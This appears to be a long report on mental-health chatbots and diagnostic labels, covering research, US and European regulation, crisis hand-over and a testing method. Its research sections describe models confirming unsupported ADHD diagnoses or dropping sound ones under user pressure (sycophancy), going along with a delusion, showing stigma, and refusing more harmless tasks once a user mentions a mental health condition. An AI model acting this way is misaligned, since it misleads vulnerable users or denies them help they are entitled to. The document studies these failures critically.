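The researchers invented the scenarios and set the standard for a justified reply without an outside panel. The raters weren't told which version of the chatbot had written each reply, but they could often tell from its content.

The researchers also opened a new chat for each "turn" and pasted in everything the user had written so far, without the chatbot's earlier replies. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it can't show what happens after a chatbot has partly agreed. A real conversation could go worse, because each reply builds on the last, or better, because an early note of caution remains in the chat.

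The two versions differed in length and wording as well as in the user's certainty. By the fifth message, the conviction prompts averaged 106 words and mentioned ADHD six times, while the evidence prompts averaged 67 words and mentioned it about once. Some of the effect may therefore come from repeating the term. All 24 scenarios also used the same conviction script, so the study tested only one way of insisting.

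The conviction version also offered more ways to fail, because a reply can mistake a screening result for a diagnosis only if the user mentions a screening result. Qin and colleagues checked this with a narrower measure that counted only replies confirming ADHD without support. It showed the same pattern, with the rate of such replies rising from 4.9 to 33.3 per cent in the conviction version and from 4.2 to 7.6 per cent in the evidence version. The researchers also gave a positive screen a little weight, so a reply could move up to "possible, worth assessing" without counting as a failure.

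Two of the paper's results are hard to reconcile. For the fifth message of the conviction version, the paper reports that 93.8 per cent of ChatGPT's replies, 85.4 per cent of Gemini's and 70.8 per cent of Doubao's were "appropriately bounded", meaning that they handled the demand for confirmation properly. Each chatbot gave 48 replies, so these percentages correspond to 45, 41 and 34 replies, or 120 out of 144. Only 24 replies were not appropriately bounded, yet the raters counted 55 unsupported labels at the same message. At least 31 replies must therefore have been appropriately bounded and also contained an unsupported label.

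Some overlap makes sense, because a reply can decline to confirm ADHD in its first sentence and then give tips for managing "your ADHD". It is much harder to explain why, of the 48 replies that raters counted as confirming ADHD without support, at least 24 must also have been counted as properly bounded. The article doesn't discuss this conflict. If the bounded figures are the better guide, the failure rate at the fifth message was about 17 per cent, not far above the 11.8 per cent in the evidence version.

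The reported margins of error look too narrow as well. In the paper's statistical model, the odds ratio between the two versions was 4.81 times as large at the fifth message as at the first, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.90 to 7.97. A rough calculation from the raw counts, which treats the replies as independent, gives an interval from about 1.6 to 11.6. Even the wider interval excludes 1, so the direction of the effect is believable, but 38 per cent is an unreliable figure for planning.

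### Why chatbots give way

The likely mechanism is sycophancy, which training on human ratings tends to reward.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) isolated this tendency better than the ADHD study did, because its simulated patients added no clinical information. Nine models each read 1,391 cases from general medicine and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. The patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns. On average, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis 23.2 per cent of the time, and 32.1 per cent when it was a close alternative to the right answer. Of the best two models, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted close alternatives in 10.7 per cent of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 per cent.

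Some patients insisted they had a disease that the researchers had made up. Gemma 3 27B accepted the diagnosis half the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

Besides agreeing with a user's idea, a model may change its diagnosis simply because the user doubts it. When a patient expressed mild doubt and suggested no alternative, the models changed their leading diagnosis 65 per cent of the time, more often than they did for most patients who named a disease. A user who replies "no, it's not just stress" could therefore cause a chatbot to drop a sound answer without giving it a reason.

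The most persuasive patients claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed for years, and the models accepted this claim in 43 per cent of conversations. Such claims are difficult for a chatbot to handle because some people with ADHD really have been overlooked. A history of dismissal is a good reason to ask more questions and take the person seriously, but it doesn't make any particular diagnosis more likely.

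Medical training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3 per cent of conversations about close alternatives, compared with 79.2 per cent for Gemma 3. The cases contained more clinical detail than most people would write, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the exact rates may not apply to a support chatbot.

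Empathic chatbots could be especially likely to give in when a user insists on a diagnosis. Manoranjan and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them validate incorrect beliefs more often. They also cite evidence that warning people about sycophancy changes how they see the chatbot but not how much it influences them. A reminder that the chatbot can make mistakes is therefore a weak defence.

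### Keeping evidence apart from belief

A developer could make a chatbot harder to sway by storing what the user reports separately from what they believe. The system would sort each message into two lists. The evidence list would hold symptoms, when they began, where they occur, what they interfere with and what else might explain them. The belief list would hold what the user thinks they have, how sure they are and what they want from the chatbot.

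The part of the system that judges the diagnosis would read only the evidence list, so a message that added nothing to it couldn't change the judgement. The part that words the reply would read both lists, because ignoring someone's conviction would be cold. Four invented messages show how the sorting might work:

| Message | Evidence list | Belief list |
|---|---|---|
| "I got a positive result on an online ADHD test." | Positive screen (weak evidence) | May see the result as proof |
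| "Those ADHD videos are literally me." | Nothing yet; ask for an example | Identifies with the videos |
| "I was always in trouble at school for losing things." | Possible childhood onset | Nothing |
| "I know I have it. Just say it." | Nothing | Certain; wants confirmation |

After the last message, the chatbot might reply:

> You've recognised a lot of yourself in this, and I can see why you want a straight answer. I can't confirm ADHD from what you've told me so far. A positive screen is a good reason to get assessed, but most people who screen positive don't have ADHD. An assessor would want to know about you losing things at school. Did it happen at home too?

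Whichever of the four reply policies the developer had chosen, insistence alone would not move the chatbot on to a more definite one.

This design appears to be untested. PsyCIDRA, the interviewing system that keeps private notes on the evidence, is similar, but its researchers compared whole systems and didn't measure whether the notes made it harder to sway. A first trial could use Qin and colleagues' scenarios. Researchers could run the conviction version with and without the two lists, ideally as continuous conversations, and compare the rates of unsupported labels. They would also need to run the evidence version, because a chatbot that never changed its mind would do well on the conviction version despite being useless.

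The sorting step is the weak point, because a language model would do it and could give in to the user's pressure at that step. For example, it might record the belief "I've always had ADHD" as evidence of childhood onset. Users who have read the criteria may also describe their lives in the manual's words. Asking for a concrete example helps in both cases. Users who can see the evidence list can correct it and see what would change the answer.

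Chatbots that remember users between conversations have a further reason to distinguish self-diagnoses from clinicians' diagnoses. If a chatbot stores "user has ADHD" because the user insisted on it one evening, the next conversation starts from a self-diagnosis that looks exactly like a clinician's. The stored note should include who made the diagnosis and when.

### Stigma towards people with mental illness

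A clinician's diagnosis deserves more weight than a self-diagnosis because the clinician has assessed the person, and a chatbot has no grounds for overturning it after a few messages. For users with a clinician's diagnosis, the greater danger is what the chatbot assumes about people with that diagnosis.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) measured such assumptions with questions from a survey of the American public. They gave five models short descriptions of people with symptoms of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, and of someone with ordinary daily troubles. They then asked, for example, whether the model would work closely with the person, live next door to them or expect them to be violent.

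GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers in 38 per cent of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 75 per cent, even with instructions designed to make them behave like good therapists. For alcohol dependence, the rates were 43 and 79 per cent. Four of the five models showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression, and none showed any towards daily troubles. Larger models weren't clearly better than smaller ones.

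These descriptions name no diagnosis, so the experiment can't show what a label adds to the symptoms. One of the questions was also about someone marrying into the model's family, which it doesn't have, and its answer may not predict how it would treat a user. A second experiment in the same paper is closer to real use. The researchers sent the models messages from imaginary people in difficulty, including one who wondered why everyone was acting normally "when I know I'm actually dead". Every model invited the person to say more, but none told them that they were alive, so in this case accepting the person's own account without question meant going along with a delusion.

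Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, examined the reasoning as well as the answers of eight newer models. The researchers work for BetterHelp, an online therapy company, which funded the study. The models often gave acceptable answers for stigmatising reasons. One model's reasoning was that a depressed woman could marry into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that a lasting condition would be a reason to refuse.

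Most models treated everyday troubles such as occasional worry, sadness and bad nights as signs of mental illness, and did so more when instructed to act as a therapist. This is the most relevant result for empathic chatbots, because developers of support chatbots often give exactly that instruction.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best on this description, with 18 stigmatising statements compared with 40 to 58 for other models. But it also counted the statements, including its own. Some of its judgements are also debatable. For the descriptions of bipolar and eating disorders, it counted many statements as stigmatising because they treated behaviour as a symptom, although the researchers had written those descriptions to show symptoms.

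### How disclosing a diagnosis changes the reply

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, directly tested the effect of a label. They asked six models for advice on everyday choices, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. Half of the prompts in the comparison said the user was autistic, and the rest were otherwise identical. The whole experiment covered 12 stereotypes about autism and produced 345,000 replies.

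Disclosing autism made the models about 2.4 times as likely, on average, to advise turning down a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of advising this rose from 15.5 to 74.4 per cent. Most models also became more likely to advise against going on a date, trying something new or confronting someone. Disclosure had little effect in some other scenarios, such as those about honesty.

Advice that changes with a diagnosis isn't necessarily biased, since an autistic person who finds parties exhausting may be glad to hear that staying at home is fine. But the models changed their advice because of a single word, without asking whether the person finds parties exhausting. The experiment ruled out asking by forcing a choice between two options. All six models are also well behind current ones, so the percentages are probably out of date.

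Disclosing a mental health condition might also reduce the practical help people get. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents a set of harmless tasks, sometimes after a short biography of the user. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.5 per cent without a biography, 50.7 with one about work and hobbies, and 44.6 when the biography also included the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Refusals of these tasks also increased. More than half of the drop in score came from adding any biography at all, and across the models the effect of mentioning the condition was modest and often not statistically reliable.

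### When an old diagnosis hides a new problem

Suppose a woman with a diagnosis of panic disorder tells a chatbot that she gets breathless on the stairs. Breathlessness is a symptom of panic attacks, so a chatbot that has her diagnosis on record may attribute it to panic and offer her a breathing exercise, even though the cause could be anaemia or a heart problem.

Clinicians call this mistake diagnostic overshadowing. *Although I'm mentally ill*, a study of people's experiences of healthcare, defines it as attributing physical symptoms to an existing psychiatric diagnosis, which delays or prevents a proper physical examination. Participants described this happening after they disclosed a diagnosis. Some also felt their diagnosis made officials take them less seriously. One participant with borderline personality disorder and a record of cannabis abuse said they had never felt they had a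 chance.

The closest test on language models concerns a known trauma, which can overshadow other problems in a similar way. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, 2025) reports how four models and 232 mental health professionals judged descriptions of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or a substance use disorder. Some descriptions also included a car accident or a sexual assault that happened *after* the symptoms began and had not led to PTSD.

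When the description included a trauma, all four models rated PTSD as much more likely. Their ratings typically rose from 1 to between 3 and 6 on a seven-point scale. Some increase is reasonable, because a PTSD diagnosis requires a traumatic event. When the models had to choose one diagnosis, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were right every time. Llama sometimes chose PTSD for the person with OCD, but only when the description included a sexual assault. Overall, the models showed less of this bias than the professionals did.

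That is encouraging, but each description contained enough information to support the right diagnosis, whereas the breathless woman has given the chatbot only one symptom and an old diagnosis. It would be sensible for the system to consider any new symptom first without the existing diagnosis and then with it. If the two answers differ, the chatbot can ask, "Does this feel like your usual panic attacks, or is it different?" Breathlessness that comes on with exertion needs a doctor in either case.

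### What users want from the label

Many people with a diagnosis like using chatbots. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Use for Mental Health*, analysed 38,277 social media posts and found strongly positive feelings among people who mentioned ADHD or autism. They often described practical help or useful feedback. Posts about schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were more negative. People who post about chatbots aren't typical users, and a language model classified the posts. Because the posts are about liking chatbots, they are only indirect evidence that people with ADHD find the label itself useful when talking to one.

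People with experience of therapy seem to set their own limits on chatbot use. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and used chatbots for support. The participants valued immediate replies, the lack of judgement and being able to disclose things at their own pace. They found chatbots useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma or a crisis.

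The clearest evidence that some people want a chatbot to know their diagnosis comes from Wohn and colleagues' interviews with 11 autistic adults. Most said they would disclose their autism if they wanted advice about other people, and one said they wouldn't. Several thought the replies to autistic users were more specific and gave them things they could do. One was so pleased that she planned to tell ChatGPT about her autism straight after the interview.

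Participants disagreed about the cautious advice. One appreciated it because being pushed into things could lead to burnout. Another was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out. A third said the advice was "keeping you safe" but "not helping you be you". Some changed their view from one scenario to the next, so a single setting for autistic users would not always suit even the same person.

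The participants' suggestions would give users more control over the label. Some preferred to describe the relevant traits, such as being very logical or struggling in groups, without naming autism. Others wanted a menu where they could enter those traits, or a way to compare answers with and without the diagnosis. A chatbot could start more simply by asking users who mention a diagnosis what, if anything, they want it to do differently.

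## Legal limits and handing over to a clinician

Some laws may forbid whichever reply a developer prefers. American states mostly regulate who may provide mental health care or claim to provide it. Medical device regulators look at what the maker intends the software to do. A single reply can therefore break a state law, make the product a medical device, or both.

No statute clearly separates information, wellness support, screening and diagnosis, but the usual boundaries are fairly clear. A page that lists the symptoms of depression is information, because every reader sees the same text. A breathing exercise for stress is wellness support, as long as nobody markets it for a disorder. Software is screening when it uses a person's answers to estimate whether she may have a condition, and diagnosing when it tells her that she has it. A chatbot can go from giving information to diagnosing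 within a few messages.

### What the American states forbid

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, is the strictest of the early laws. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health. That rules out a chatbot that offers diagnoses, and the word "improve" could also cover one that only listens. Self-help and educational materials are exempt if they don't purport to offer therapy, but it is unclear whether a conversation can count as self-help material.

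The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from stating or implying that an AI system can provide professional mental health care. It also prohibits them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would be professional care if a person did it, and its definition of that care includes diagnosis. A general-purpose chatbot that happens to name a disorder may escape the second rule. A developer who has turned the DSM into a decision tree would find it much harder to argue that the product wasn't programmed for diagnosis. This is awkward because decision trees reduced wrong diagnoses in the tests by Sarma and colleagues.

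The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before first use, after more than seven days without use and whenever a user asks. The supplier may not sell what users type and may share it only in limited cases. The law neither bans chatbots from diagnosing nor licenses them to do so. A supplier accused of unlicensed practice can defend itself by showing that it filed and followed a written safety policy. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and how testing ensures that the chatbot poses no greater risk than a human therapist would.

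The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits wording which implies that a licensed person is providing an AI system's "care, advice, reports, or assessments". A chatbot would break this law if it wrote "in my clinical opinion as a psychologist", but might not if it wrote "you have depression". But an older Californian law makes it a crime to diagnose a mental condition without a medical licence, and it is uncertain how a court would apply that law to software.

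A stricter Californian bill would have required providers to get a person's consent before AI screened them for psychotherapy, and a licensed professional to review any detection of mental states (CalMatters, *SB 903*, 2026). Only one legislator voted against it in the final votes, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

Five other states passed laws in 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists them as Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, alongside Illinois and Nevada. Tennessee only forbids advertising or presenting an AI system as a mental health professional, so "ban" is too strong a word for its law. The other four 2026 laws restrict the care itself. Maine, for example, treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict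 AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026).

| State | Operative words | What the law forbids | Highest penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | "diagnose, treat, or improve" | Offering therapy, including diagnosis, without a licensed professional | $10,000 |
| Nevada | "specifically programmed" | Claiming to provide care, or building a product to provide it, including diagnosis | $15,000 |
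| Utah | "not a human" | Hiding that the chatbot is AI; selling users' data | $2,500 |
| California | "care, advice, reports, or assessments" | Implying that a licensed person provides them | Each prohibited term counts separately |
| Tennessee | "qualified mental health professional" | Claiming that AI is one, or can act as one | $5,000 |

The Tennessee wording comes from Moen's (2026) *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey on an app company's website. The penalty also appears in *6 states regulating AI in mental health*, from Becker's Behavioral Health.

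Secondary sources disagree on some start dates, so a developer should check the statutes. For Maine, the law firm Orrick gives 14 July 2026 and Becker's gives 29 July. For Rhode Island's therapy law, Becker's gives January 2027, while Moen and Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) give 22 June 2026. Manatt also lists a separate Rhode Island chatbot law that starts in January, which may explain the disagreement.

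States without a chatbot law can still act. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, for practising medicine without a licence. One of its characters had allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and given a made-up licence number. Pennsylvania is seeking an injunction under its Medical Practice Act, without first proving that the chatbot hurt anyone. No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt wrote its survey.

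### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

In American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices but leaves low-risk wellness products alone. Its wellness guidance, revised in January 2026, allows claims about relaxation or managing stress. A product that claims to diagnose or treat an anxiety disorder doesn't count as a wellness product.

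The FDA also revised its guidance on clinical decision support that month. Software that suggests diagnoses to a health professional can fall outside device regulation if the professional can check the basis for each suggestion and doesn't have to rely on the suggestions. The FDA previously treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. It now doesn't intend to enforce device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Neither policy covers a chatbot that gives its suggestions to patients.

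An older FDA policy is more useful for public chatbots. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. Such a list closely resembles the reply that named grief, depression and a thyroid problem as possibilities. But the FDA wrote the policy with simple symptom checkers in mind and could take a different view of a chatbot that talks with someone every night.

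In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about mental health devices that use generative AI. The committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults diagnosed with depression, and then what would change if people could buy it without a prescription. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but no generative AI devices for mental health, so it had not authorised any generative AI chatbot to diagnose mental disorders.

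In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Canvas Dx, software that helps clinicians to diagnose autism, a condition included in the DSM. It combines questionnaires for parents and clinicians with videos of the child. In its main study of 425 children, it gave no result for about two thirds of them. Among the rest, about 81 per cent of its positive results and 98 per cent of its negative results were right. A chatbot that declined to answer whenever it lacked enough information might do so about as often, which would frustrate its users.

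The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a device by its maker's intended purpose and excludes general wellness software. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. EU guidance puts software in class III, the highest, if it provides therapy for depression and adapts that therapy to its own diagnostic findings. An empathic chatbot that diagnosed people and then treated them could also be in class III. The European Commission proposed looser rules for some software in December 2025.

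Great Britain still uses rules based on older EU law, which put more software in class I than the current EU rules do. Makers of class I software declare that it meets the requirements themselves, without an outside assessment. Software that allows direct diagnosis is in class IIa. Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules.

### The four replies under these rules

The table applies the rules to the four replies to the bereaved woman, assuming they come from a product built for mental health support. Several entries are matters of judgement, because courts and regulators have decided very few cases.

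| Reply | FDA | EU and Great Britain | Illinois and Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never name a condition | Wellness, if the maker promises only general support | Usually not a device | Risky if the maker presents it as therapy |
| Describe and refer | Probably low-risk | Unclear, because the advice depends on her symptoms | Uncertain |
| Name a possibility | Probably a device, but of a kind the FDA may leave alone | Probably a device; at least class IIa in the EU | Probably a breach |
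| State a diagnosis | A device that needs authorisation | A device; at least class IIa in the EU | Almost certainly a breach |

The legal risk rises with the certainty of the label, but a warm reply can also carry risk. "I'm so sorry about your dad" is harmless in a wellness app but is part of an unlawful service in an Illinois product that calls itself a therapist. None of the four replies breaks California's impersonation law, because none implies that a licensed person wrote it.

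A disclaimer such as "this is not a diagnosis" gives limited protection because regulators also look at the product's advertising and what it does. If the developer instructs the model to work through the DSM and give the best match, those instructions could also count as evidence that the product is meant to diagnose, despite the disclaimer.

Naming a possible diagnosis seemed the best reply for this woman, but it is legally risky in Illinois and Nevada. A developer who wants one product for the whole country would probably have to make the chatbot describe her symptoms and suggest an assessment instead. She would not get a direct answer to her question, but the chatbot could still give her general information about grief and depression.

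### Letting the criteria serve a clinician

A chatbot can also use the criteria to help a clinician. It records the patient's symptoms and sends a provisional assessment to the clinician, who meets the patient, decides what the assessment means and explains this to the patient.

Limbic Access, a chatbot made by the London company Limbic, does something close to this. People use it to refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, England's programme for anxiety and depression. It asks for their details, invites them to describe their main problem and gives them the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questionnaires. A machine-learning model then predicts the most likely problem and selects further questionnaires to match. A clinician receives all this before the assessment appointment. Limbic Access is a class IIa medical device in Britain, so an independent body had to approve it.

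Limbic reports 93 per cent accuracy across eight common disorders, but that figure is hard to interpret without the sensitivity and positive predictive value for each disorder. If the eight disorders were equally common, each patient had exactly one, and the company scored every disorder as a separate yes-or-no question, a program that always answered "no" would be right 87.5 per cent of the time. Limbic may have scored its model more strictly, but a service should ask how it calculated the figure before relying on it.

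There is better evidence that the chatbot increases referrals. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht et al., 2024) studied 129,400 patients at 28 NHS services. Referrals rose by 15 per cent at services that introduced Limbic Access and by 6 per cent at similar services that didn't. The increase was larger among people from ethnic minorities. Most of the researchers worked for Limbic, and the services weren't randomly assigned. The study also didn't test whether the chatbot predicted patients' problems correctly.

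This arrangement eases the base-rate problem, because people who refer themselves for treatment are much more likely to have a disorder than the general public. A clinician can also catch many of the mistakes before the patient hears about them.

For the bereaved woman, the chatbot might finish like this:

> Thank you for telling me all this. I've written down what you said about your sleep, your appetite and your dad, so you won't have to start from the beginning. You can change anything I've got wrong. The clinician will also see a short list of things to consider, and grief is on it. They'll talk with you about what fits. Would you like to see the list?

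The clinician should see each symptom beside the woman's own words, and should also see that there is no information about past mania or how she is managing at work. The list would give ordinary grief first, with depression and a physical illness as alternatives. Quoting her words makes the suggestions easy to check, and fits the FDA's conditions better than giving a probability alone. If she asks to see the list, the chatbot should show it so that she can correct it.

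An assessment written three weeks after her father's death may be out of date by an appointment at nine weeks. Her sleep may have recovered, or she may have passed the ICD-11's one-month minimum and become worse. The chatbot should ask about the main symptoms again shortly before the appointment.

Some American laws make even this arrangement difficult. In Illinois, therapists may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states" or communicate therapeutically with clients. The Act counts "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in a clinical setting as therapeutic communication, so a therapist's intake chatbot might have to ask about the death without offering comfort. The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so its effect on a psychiatrist's clinic is unclear. Nevada lets clinicians use AI only for administrative tasks such as scheduling and managing records.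 According to Manatt, Colorado and Maine also bar AI from therapeutic communication with clients.

Vermont is more permissive and lets professionals use AI tools that meet federal privacy rules if they review and approve the mental health services provided. Utah exempts software from its rules for mental health chatbots if the software only analyses what people write in order to connect them with a human therapist. A chatbot that also offered support would probably lose that exemption.

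### Errors and stored labels

A clinician who diagnoses a patient with depression is responsible for that diagnosis, whatever the software suggested. Illinois requires professionals to take full responsibility for the AI tools they use, including the tools' output and use of data, and Maine has a similar rule. The maker remains responsible for a defective product, and the clinic for choosing it and training its staff. It is less certain how a court would divide the blame. Manatt found that in the first half of 2026 no state passed a law on liability for harm from AI. One bill would have stopped developers from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the software.

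Making the clinician responsible doesn't guarantee a careful review. A clinician with ten minutes and a screen that already shows "depression" may look mainly for evidence that fits. It would be safer to show the symptoms first, and the software's suggestion only after the clinician has recorded a view. The service could then count how often clinicians and the software disagree, because if they never do, the clinicians may have stopped checking.

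Staff in NHS Talking Therapies record a "problem descriptor", because many of them aren't qualified to diagnose. The record should label a chatbot's suggestion even more tentatively, for example as "possible depression, suggested by software on 3 March, not yet reviewed". After the appointment, the clinician should confirm the suggestion, replace it or mark it as rejected. Deleting a rejected suggestion completely could hide an error that someone later needs to investigate, but it shouldn't stay in the patient's list of diagnoses, where another doctor or an insurer might mistake it for a fact.

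Patients can often read their records, and some in the review by Perkins and colleagues were distressed to find a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned to them. Finding one that no human had made would be worse. EU and UK data protection law treats a guess about someone's mental health as sensitive personal data, and that person can ask for a copy and have errors corrected. Utah's law defines health information broadly enough to include such a guess. A chatbot supplier in Utah may give it to a health care provider who asks, if the user consents.

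### Signs that need a human straight away

Some situations are urgent whatever the diagnosis. In *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions*, Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues asked a panel of experts which signs a chatbot should watch for and what it should do about each. Fifty-two people took part in the first round and 39 finished the second. They replaced the names of disorders with symptoms, so "depressive disorders" became "depressive symptoms", because they thought chatbots should not try to diagnose.

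The panel chose emergency contacts as the minimum response to suicidal thoughts, suicidal intent or attempts, and harassment or abuse. For most of the other 11 areas on its final list, including self-harm and depressive symptoms, it chose a suggestion to contact a mental health professional. It considered self-help techniques enough for anxiety and sympathetic listening enough for loneliness.

Nearly all the panellists worked in Italy and most were early in their careers, so the panel's list is a useful starting point but not a standard. The paper is also unclear about psychosis, because the final list ranks "psychotic symptoms" third but, according to the text, the panel removed "psychotic symptoms (hallucinations and delusions)". The panel had split psychosis into two entries in the first round and may have removed only one of them.

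It also dropped mania, on the grounds that a chatbot can't reliably detect it from text. A chatbot will miss many cases, but it can respond to the ones people describe plainly, and it shouldn't ignore someone who writes that he has barely slept for nine days and is about to spend his savings.

A developer's list should therefore be wider than the panel's. A chatbot should direct the person to emergency services or a crisis team, without waiting to finish its questions, if they describe any of these:

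- an overdose, a serious injury or a suicide attempt, even if they now feel fine
- a plan to end their life, or an intention to do so soon
- an intention to hurt someone else
- violence or abuse that puts them or a child in danger now
- voices telling them to do something dangerous, or beliefs that could lead them to do it
- very little sleep with unusual energy and reckless decisions
- sudden confusion, or being unable to eat or drink
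- hallucinations, delusions or severe confusion soon after giving birth
- chest pain, trouble breathing or seizures, including during withdrawal from alcohol or drugs

Suicidal thoughts without a plan also need a prompt response, but not always an ambulance. The chatbot should give the person a crisis line number and ask directly whether they intend to act and have the means. If the bereaved woman wrote that she sometimes wished she hadn't woken up, sending the police could make her afraid to mention it again.

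The law increasingly requires chatbot operators to detect signs of a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, and respond, for example with the number of the 988 crisis line. Six of the eight chatbot laws that Manatt counted in 2026 do so. California already requires companies to monitor chats for suicidal thoughts, as LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* reports. Illinois, however, forbids therapists to let AI detect mental states, and its law has no explicit exception for a crisis.

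Giving a phone number is a poor way to hand over someone who can barely type. If a service has staff on duty, the chatbot should connect the person to one of them, pass on what the person has said and stay in the conversation until a human answers. If no staff are on duty, the chatbot should put the number in the first line, keep the message short and ask whether anyone nearby can help.

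## Testing a chatbot for harmful labelling

Once a developer has chosen how the chatbot should reply, someone has to test its replies. It may name disorders despite its instructions, or follow them so strictly that it never sends anyone to a doctor. The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, is still exploring how to evaluate the safety of digital mental health tools (*AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026), but a small team could run a useful test now.

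### Four groups of conversations

The test needs four groups of cases, because a chatbot can do well with one kind of user and badly with another.

| Group | Example | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distress | The bereaved woman at three weeks | Support her without suggesting that she has a disorder |
| Symptoms short of a disorder | A man with three symptoms of depression who is still coping at work | Describe the symptoms and explain when to seek an assessment |
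| A clear disorder | A woman with seven symptoms for three months who has stopped going to work | Make sure she knows she needs an assessment |
| A false self-diagnosis | A student who is sure he has ADHD but could concentrate well until he stopped sleeping last month | Take the problem seriously without confirming ADHD |

Each case has a file of facts, and the simulated user reveals most of them only if the chatbot asks. At least two clinicians independently read the whole file and decide whether and how soon the person needs an assessment. Clinicians often disagree about depression, so the team should report disputed cases separately.

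Testers have to judge a label against what the user has told the chatbot so far. If the chatbot names depression after one short message, the label is unsupported, even if the case file later shows that it was correct.

Conversations should run for about ten messages. In the false self-diagnosis group, the user can become more certain during the chat without adding evidence. The ADHD study by Qin and colleagues also varied certainty this way, but not within one continuous chat. The team can also repeat some cases with a single detail changed. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes a safety study that ran each case in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race and gender. If the chatbot labels one version of the user but not another, the symptoms can't be the reason.

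### Four separate scores

The **unsupported labels** metric is the share of conversations with at least one unsupported label, including indirect ones such as "So many people with depression feel just like you."

**Missed needs** are the share of people who needed an assessment but never got clear advice to seek one.

The **appropriate referrals** score is the share of the chatbot's referrals that the person needed and that pointed to a suitable service. The score drops if a chatbot avoids missing anyone by sending everyone to a doctor.

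**Empathy** is a rating of how well the replies show an understanding of what the user meant. The people who rate it shouldn't also score the labels, because a warm reply may seem more accurate than it is.

### Why one average hides the trade-off

The following figures are invented. Two systems each have 1,200 conversations with simulated users, 300 from each group. Of the 1,200 users, 400 need an assessment. They are the 300 with a clear disorder and 100 of the 300 whose symptoms fall short of one. System A never names a condition, and system B names conditions freely.

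| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations without an unsupported label | 1,200 of 1,200 (100%) | 990 of 1,200 (82.5%) |
| Needs for assessment caught | 240 of 400 (60%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Appropriate referrals | 240 of 300 (80%) | 380 of 608 (62.5%) |
| Empathy | 4.5 of 5 (90%) | 4.5 of 5 (90%) |
| Average | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The averages are identical, but system A leaves 160 people without advice they need, while system B gives 210 people an unsupported label. A developer who saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer either system and would not know what to fix.

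To choose between them, someone has to decide how bad each error is. A simple cost adds the number of unsupported labels to the number of missed needs, after multiplying the missed needs by a weight:

| Weight of a missed need | Cost of system A | Cost of system B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 230 | A |
| 1.5 | 240 | 240 | Neither |
| 2 | 320 | 250 | B |

The ranking also depends on who uses the chatbot. The test uses groups of equal size, but a public chatbot might have far more users in ordinary distress. Suppose that of 1,000 users, 700 are in ordinary distress, 150 have symptoms short of a disorder, 50 have a clear disorder and 100 have a false self-diagnosis. Suppose also that system B's rates of unsupported labels in those groups are 10, 25, 5 and 30 per cent, which fit the 210 labels in the test.

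System B would then give 140 people an unsupported label and miss about 7 who need an assessment. System A would miss about 47 if it overlooks 60 per cent of the people in need whose symptoms fall short of a disorder and a third of those with a clear disorder. If a missed need counts as twice as bad as an unsupported label, system A now has the lower weighted error total, 93 against 153. System B becomes better only if a missed need is more than 3.5 times as bad as an unsupported label.

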